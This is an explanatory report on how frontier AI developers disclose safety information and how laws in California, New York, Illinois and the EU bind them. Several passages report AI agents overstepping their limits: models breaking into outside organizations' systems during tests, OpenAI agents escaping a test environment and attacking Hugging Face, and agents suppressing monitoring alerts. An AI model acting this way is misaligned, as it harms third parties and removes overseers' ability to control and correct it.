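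Disclosure also varied by type of information. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a product, while a published risk could help a customer who later sues.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The index measures openness whether or not a company promised it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, instead scored companies against their own promises. They covered the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. For evidence, they searched only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024,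 excluding leaks and press reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety. Earlier signatories tended to score higher than later ones.

A company scored zero on an indicator if its documents fell short or if the researchers found no documents at all, so silence counted as non-compliance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could have honoured the other seven in private and still scored badly on them. The researchers thought the method fair because the companies had made their promises so publicly and had spoken in favour of transparency.

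The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some signatories barely develop models and have few weights to protect, and others may have kept quiet for fear of helping thieves. Milgrom's sceptical buyer would assume the worst of all of them, but that is unfair if disclosure has drawbacks of its own.

Later evidence suggests that companies could easily have disclosed at least an outline of how they protect their model weights. When Wan and colleagues examined the same subject for the 2025 index, eight of their 13 companies described how they prevent theft of their weights. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both withheld other information on security grounds. The two groups of companies overlap only in part, but much of the earlier silence may have been only because nobody had asked for the information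 in a fixed format.

Wang and colleagues also noted that the scope of the promises changed. The July 2023 commitments apply to models more powerful than the industry frontier, while the September commitments apply to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. A September signatory such as Cohere could therefore have to report on a model well behind the frontier, when OpenAI or Google would not have to for a model of the same quality. The researchers recommend that future commitments have precise wording and a deadline, such as a public report due after six months on what each company has done.

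The study covers only the end of 2024, so it cannot show whether companies were disclosing more or less than before. Several flagship releases in 2025 offer better evidence on this.

### Late and missing model reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It had labelled the release experimental and considered the documentation due only at a later stage, though anyone could already use the model. In August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reports on individual models, so the wording alone cannot settle the dispute.

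OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get one. OpenAI already had stronger models, so the wording of the White House commitments probably supports this defence. In May the company opened a web page for safety test results and included some for GPT-4.1. Customers got part of the information a month late, without the discussion of risks that a system card usually includes.

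xAI took longer. It released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models available, on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the company in public in the meantime. xAI had never signed the White House commitments, so it had not even made the loosely worded promise that its rivals had.

None of the three companies clearly violated the wording of a promise. The releases also came within four months of one another, so each company probably faced a smaller penalty than it would have alone.

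It is harder to tell whether the delays continued in 2026, because the index has not scored any flagship chosen after May 2025. A late report could now violate California law, which requires developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

Anthropic did keep two voluntary schedules in 2026. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Its first two Risk Reports followed in February and on 14 August, just within the six-month limit it had set.

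A report tied to a release also misses any model the company never releases. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the August document revealed an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to sell it, so the public might never have heard of it if the company had promised only to publish a system card at launch.

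### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports in the same revision that dropped its pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separately lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

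Anthropic said it withdrew the promise because the total risk depends on several developers. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the paused company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Two narrower promises to delay remain. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions hold, and it expects to often lack the information to tell. An amendment in April clarified that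 it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

Critics objected less to this reasoning than to what Anthropic had previously let people believe. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled many conversations in which Anthropic employees contrasted the policy with vaguer talk about not advancing AI capabilities. They told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. If his memory is accurate, staff encouraged the misunderstanding that the company now regrets.

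Anthropic had already loosened a smaller commitment. Its first policy required a round of tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter deadline led to rushed work. That reason is plausible, and Anthropic reported the lapse itself, but outsiders could still see that missing the deadline had led the company to loosen it.

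Readers received much more information in 2026. A Risk Report covers all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, Anthropic must state where its practice has departed from what the previous report described and which goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap it has missed. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments, though it accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

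The blogger thezvi was sceptical of the idea of a risk report but changed his mind after reading the 186-page August edition (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose, and that his view of the company had improved moderately. He added the condition that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst, which readers of the public version cannot check.

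Outside reviewers can check some of what developers withhold. For a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In the public table of contents of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with a note that it was redacted. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had access to a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages omitted from the public version of the report.

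Under version 3.0, however, Anthropic must obtain such a review only if the redactions are so heavy that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions, and if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish criticism as long as they reveal nothing confidential.

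Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. The April change let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and veto the choice of reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose the existence of each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason for each. This makes it easier to detect increases in redaction from one report to the next.

Two other changes in July went the opposite way. Version 3.0 had promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, and relied on them to object if the public version left out too much. Anthropic now guarantees it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. It said that the company was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. That reason is sensible, but fewer people can now compare the unredacted report with the public one.

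The July amendment also clarified that the threshold for a highly capable model requires AI progress to actually speed up. If AI tools did much of the research but another bottleneck kept the pace of progress the same, the threshold would not be crossed. This could delay compulsory review, which depends on the threshold. The trust can still request a review earlier, so any delay depends largely on its willingness to use that power.

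### Incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026

No voluntary promise described so far sets a deadline for telling the public that something has gone wrong. Two disclosures by Anthropic in the summer of 2026 show how long this can take, even at a company that publishes more than most.

Anthropic's August Risk Report revealed a gap in the company's safeguards. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, about four months after it closed and fifteen months after it opened. Outsiders would have had almost no way of finding it. Most of the press led with a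 different part of the report, in which Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

In the other disclosure, on 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the announcement.

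Anthropic was again the first to tell the public, but it is less clear what the victims and the authorities knew before then. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, demanded details on 10 August. His follow-up letter listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including what it had disclosed to government bodies and affected parties. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs for similar incidents, and Casar asked which models and what period those runs covered. He also asked whether the company could now confirm that there had been only three incidents. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth.

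## How laws bind developers to what they publish

The large developers were already publishing safety frameworks when California passed SB 53. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's opening findings, but complained that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The law mostly requires what the more open companies were already doing. Its main addition is that the state can sue for a penalty if a large developer does not follow the safety framework it has published.

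### What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves open

The statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

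Smaller frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the section on penalties mentions only large developers, so it is unclear what happens to a small one that ignores these rules.

| Subject | What SB 53 fixes for large developers | What the developer decides |
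|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | A public document on ten subjects, which the company reviews every year and follows in practice | Thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Changes to the framework | The new text and a justification, within 30 days of a material change | Whether to change it, and why |
| Model report | Publication by the day of deployment, with summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Which assessments to run and how much detail to give |
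| Internal use | A confidential summary of risk assessments to the state every three months | A different schedule, if it is reasonable and the company notifies the state |
| Incidents | A report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | How hard to look for incidents |
| Redactions | A description and a reason, with the full text kept for five years | What to redact, within the permitted grounds |

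The framework's ten subjects include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards required once a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased model weights. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which tests a developer must run. A company that set very high thresholds and promised outside assessment only when it saw a need would probably still comply, as long as it followed its framework.

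Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The rule for trade secrets is looser than the Seoul commitments, under which a company has to weigh commercial sensitivity against the benefit to society. California requires only that a redaction be necessary to protect the secret. The developer must still say what kind of information it removed, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

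SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. This rule seems to cover blog posts and voluntary policies too, because it is not limited to the documents the law requires. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is following its own framework, so a lot depends on whether its staff report problems. The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate it. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation.

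SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a defence contract might therefore release a developer from part of a disclosure duty, and the public might not know the clause existed. This exception could become important as governments buy more from AI companies.

### Which incidents count

The 15-day deadline applies to a narrow set of events. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A developer must report harm on that scale, as well as any theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. An incident that causes no harm is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the deception materially increases catastrophic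 risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. There are no reports of deaths or injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report the incident would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July anyway.

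Anthropic's failure to run its bioweapon filters on contractors' conversations would be even harder to fit into the definition of a critical safety incident, because a gap in safeguards counts only if harm or deception follows. The state could more plausibly treat the gap as a failure to follow the company's framework, if the framework had promised that the filters would be on.

The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A company that monitors its models poorly discovers incidents later than a careful company would, so its reporting deadlines fall later too.

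Even when a developer reports, the public learns little. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state will publish an annual summary of incidents with the names removed. Because there are so few frontier developers, the state may have to leave out much more than names to keep the developers anonymous.

### Deleting a test

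Suppose a large developer's framework promises to have outside biologists test every new model before release. The test takes a week, and the company wants to delete the promise.

A company that wants to delete a test from its framework first has to check that the framework would still cover all ten required subjects. The statute requires the company to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and uses third parties, but it does not require any particular test. The company can therefore delete the test as long as the framework still describes some approach.

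Next, the company has to decide whether the change is material, a term the statute does not define. If the change is not material, the company does not have to explain it to anyone. Dropping one of five overlapping tests might not be material, but dropping the only outside test for biological weapons almost certainly would be. The attorney general could later disagree with the company's decision.

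A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for what counts as a good reason, but the justification must be honest. For example, a company would risk a penalty for a misleading statement if it wrote that it had dropped a test because the test was outdated, when its emails showed that it had done so because its next model was likely to fail.

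The 30 days also leave a gap between a change to the framework and its explanation. The company could change its framework on 1 March, release a model without the test on 10 March and publish its explanation on 31 March. Its model report would still be due on 10 March, so a careful reader might notice the biologists' absence three weeks before the explanation appeared. A court might not accept this timetable, because the law separately requires a developer to publish the framework that applies to its models.

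Some companies add steps of their own. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says that its legal team oversees changes to the document, and that material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. California's SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so OpenAI might break the law if it skipped either body, even though SB 53 does not mention them.

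Deleting the test in this way carries no fine, but skipping it while the promise is still in place could cost the company up to $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, earns about $9.6 million a week. If running the test caused a week's delay that cost the developer just over a tenth of that week's revenue, the delay would cost more than the maximum penalty for a single violation. The largest developers earn more, so the fine matters even less to them.

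The greater harm is probably to the company's reputation. In Dye's model of disclosure, a company can hide a bad result by staying silent, as companies with nothing to report do. But a company that deletes its promise under SB 53 has to publish a date and a reason. Anyone can then compare that reason with what the company's next model does, though the company's reputation suffers only if somebody reads the notice.

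### A second document for the law

A developer that can be penalized for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in it and to use vaguer language, since specific promises are easier to break. Critics of enforceable commitments can therefore argue that enforcement makes developers' promises weaker.

The risk proved real in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made an early allegation under SB 53 that OpenAI had violated the law with its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was partly about how clear OpenAI's rules were. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation embarrassing because the law demands so little, essentially that a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly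 about it".

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known to have followed. Still, other companies must have learned from the allegation that an ambiguous rule lets critics accuse them of breaking it, and that they can avoid this by writing rules that leave everything to their own discretion.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It also kept its older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach and as going beyond the law in places. Anthropic had also separated legal compliance from its voluntary policy in December 2025, with its Frontier Compliance Framework.

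OpenAI's compliance document leaves much to the company's discretion. It says the company "may" ask outside experts for input and "may" assess risk throughout a model's life. Most of its risk tiers for loss of control are "exploratory", and it has none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but it decides what is acceptable through what it calls a holistic judgement. The promises with deadlines, such as a yearly review and publishing changes within 30 days, mostly repeat what the laws already require.

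But the compliance documents also cover more risks than the voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of risk, while its newer compliance document covers four. Anthropic's voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. By July 2026, according to Anthropic, its compliance framework also assessed cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. The company's December description did not include harmful manipulation.

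Companies also did not scale back all their voluntary promises once the law applied. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The evidence therefore fits a narrower version of the critics' argument, that companies still make demanding promises but have a reason to keep them out of the document that the state can enforce.

How easily a company can withdraw a promise depends on which document contains it. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, wrote in December 2025 that the law ensures transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later it dropped its pledge to pause. That pledge was in the voluntary policy, so the 30-day rule probably did not apply. Anthropic explained the change at length anyway, but it could apparently have removed the pledge without giving a reason. Its promise to publish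 Risk Reports is in the same policy.

California might not accept the split between a developer's SB 53 framework and its voluntary policies. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the voluntary policies quite well. OpenAI says that its two documents together describe its practices. The attorney general could argue that a company cannot choose which of its safety documents counts, although no court is known to have ruled on this.

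### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act changed considerably after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an article by lawyers at Wiley. The amended law is much closer to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the amended version has lower fines than the original proposal and no rules on outside audits or whistleblowers.

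Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one template, to which Illinois added stronger whistleblower rules and an annual outside audit. Illinois's penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

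| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes |
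| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

Illinois closely follows the other states' definitions, so its shorter deadline probably applies to much the same narrow set of incidents. Developers must report these incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

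New York's law could become more demanding without another vote by the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the law gives a new state office the power to make rules. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. An office that can tighten rules can often loosen them too, so New York's duties may prove less stable than California's.

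All three laws reach developers based elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they cover any frontier developer whose models are accessible to people in the state. The firm also reports that only a handful of models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. New York exempts businesses that only use or host other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

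It is easier for a developer to write one framework that satisfies every state's law than a separate one for each state. That framework has to meet the strictest version of each rule, and the developer would gain little if one state relaxed its version.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the state laws because it regulates what developers do as well as whether they follow their own documents. Article 53 requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give this to the authorities on request. The company must also provide information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

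The training-data summary is the most significant public disclosure here, because US developers have been especially secretive about their data. The European Commission's template requires a large company to list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties but still have to publish the summary.

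Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A company that followed a weak framework could comply with California's law and still violate Article 55.

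The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but complying with the Act is mandatory, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies, as would any signatory that left the Code.

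Under the safety chapter, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days, for some other serious harms. Reportable incidents include serious security breaches and property damage far below California's $1 billion threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on this chapter, gives companies sample wording with placeholders to fill in. This makes compliance easier, particularly for developers that have never written a framework, but it may also encourage companies to produce very similar documents.

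Developers give the AI Office more information than they give the public. Under the Code, developers need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework prepared for the EU. The AI Office could notice if OpenAI weakened the fuller document, but the public could not.

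Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models itself or through outside experts, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, take a model off the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incomplete or misleading answers to its questions. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

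### When a voluntary statement creates liability

A company can also face legal action over a promise that no AI law required it to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has long treated breaking a privacy policy as deceptive, and could apply the same reasoning to a safety policy.

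The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating an order from 2012. So a developer's first broken safety promise might cost it little but could leave it under an order for many years.

Deception law treats promises about the future differently from descriptions of the present. A developer that promises to publish a report next year and later changes its mind has not deceived anyone unless it never meant to keep the promise. A web page that says "we test every model before release" is riskier, because it becomes false as soon as the company skips a test. But the company can avoid making a false statement by editing the page before it skips the test. Like SB 53, deception law works much better against companies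 that secretly break a promise than against companies that openly withdraw it.

Investors have stronger rights than consumers. Under federal securities law, someone who buys or sells shares in a private or listed company can sue over a false statement that matters to the shares' value, if the company made it knowingly or recklessly. But in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission breaks the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company said misleading. A developer that publishes no sabotage test results is therefore safer than one that publishes the favourable results and leaves out the rest.

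The rules become stricter when a company first lists its shares. It must file a registration statement, and investors can sue over a material error or omission in it without proving intent to deceive. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. Listed companies have some protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings.

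In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company may also be liable for an honestly held opinion in a registration statement if the statement omits important facts about the opinion's basis. If a developer wrote that it believed its safeguards were adequate without mentioning that an outside tester had just defeated them, investors might have a case. Courts usually dismiss claims over vaguer statements, such as "safety is our top priority."

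A stock market listing could therefore affect disclosure in opposite ways. Lawyers reviewing the registration statement have good reason to remove specific safety promises from both the filing and the company's website, but any promise that remains after the review becomes harder to break in secret. Results from companies already listed do not suggest that the market forces much openness. In the 2025 transparency index, Google and Meta scored no better on average than OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both private at the time.

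### The cases against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the best test so far of whether safety statements create liability. It followed an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and a subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models.

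The state based its case on a law against unfair competition and another against public nuisances, rather than on SB 53's penalty section. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

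Under the older laws, the state does not have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident as SB 53 defines it, and it can ask for more than a fine. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, penalties are $2,500 for each violation against each defendant, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations.

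Bonta's office and OpenAI disagree about how open the company has been. The office says the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack. It also said the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

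Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation among the claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported in October that the FTC was investigating several AI companies and that attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack.

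California's evidence comes partly from OpenAI itself. According to International Business Times UK, the complaint says the company told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press adds that Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers can see from this that a candid report may end up in a complaint. But the state is also using the questions OpenAI left unanswered against it, so saying less is not obviously safer.

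## How disclosure duties are repealed, overridden, delayed or struck down

A developer that finds a disclosure duty too burdensome has to get a president, legislators or judges to remove it, and some of them need far more agreement than others to do so. A president ended the first US reporting duty for frontier models with one signature, while supporters of overriding state AI laws have been trying to get a bill through Congress since May 2025.

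### Revocation by a successor

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers to report to the Commerce Department, but not to the public, on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later adopted. They had to describe their training plans, their protections for the model's weights and the results of their adversarial tests.

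A president needs a legal basis to impose a disclosure duty on private companies. Biden's executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies to assess whether industry can meet the needs of national defence. Critics doubted that this power covered safety tests of commercial AI models, but the order was revoked before a court settled the question.

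The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of developers in 2024, and in September it proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order, which had lasted less than 15 months. Developers of the most powerful models no longer had to share their safety test results with the federal government, and agencies no longer had instructions to carry out more than 100 other actions, according to Mondaq.

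A finished rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency that wants to repeal a rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. But the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel recent rules by simple majorities if the president agrees, so a rule completed in late 2024 would still have been vulnerable.

Trump did not need approval from Congress, a court or an agency for the revocation. A later president could demand the reports again just as quickly, as long as Congress keeps renewing the powers in the Defense Production Act. A president could just as easily revoke the voluntary scheme for testing models before release, which Trump created by executive order in June 2026.

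### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

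The order did not cancel any state law, because a president's instructions to his own officials cannot override state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution itself, treaties and acts of Congress above state law. Rules that an agency makes under powers granted by Congress can also override it.

In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this principle to a president's instructions. President George W. Bush had told state courts to reconsider the cases of Mexican prisoners who had not been told of their right to contact their consulate. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Bush the power to bind state courts in this way.

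The task force therefore has to persuade a judge with a legal argument that does not depend on the order. It could argue that a state law conflicts with an act of Congress, violates free speech or burdens trade between states too heavily. The last argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat.

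Trump's order also asked the Federal Trade Commission for a policy statement. Under the order's theory, a state law that makes developers alter a model's truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive practices. On 1 July 2026, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

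The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if EPIC is wrong, a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and courts can disagree. The theory also fits disclosure duties poorly. SB 53 requires developers to publish documents about their models but does not regulate the models' answers. It also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it is hard to see how the law could force a developer to deceive anyone.

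Mondaq notes that companies must still comply with state AI laws until a court rules otherwise. The order has probably mattered more as a warning to state legislators, who may not want to risk a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money over a bill they have not yet passed.

### Preemption by Congress

Congress, unlike the president, can override state AI laws. On 22 May 2025, the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. That margin understates the moratorium's support, because even Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise with a fellow Republican collapsed.

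The next serious attempt was bipartisan. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that for three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said these included AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data. The office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

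As a single bill, the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the sponsors split the package so that each committee could take the part it was responsible for. They introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" is ambiguous, so a state could argue that the bar does not cover laws already in force. The sponsors evidently did not intend this, because their *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

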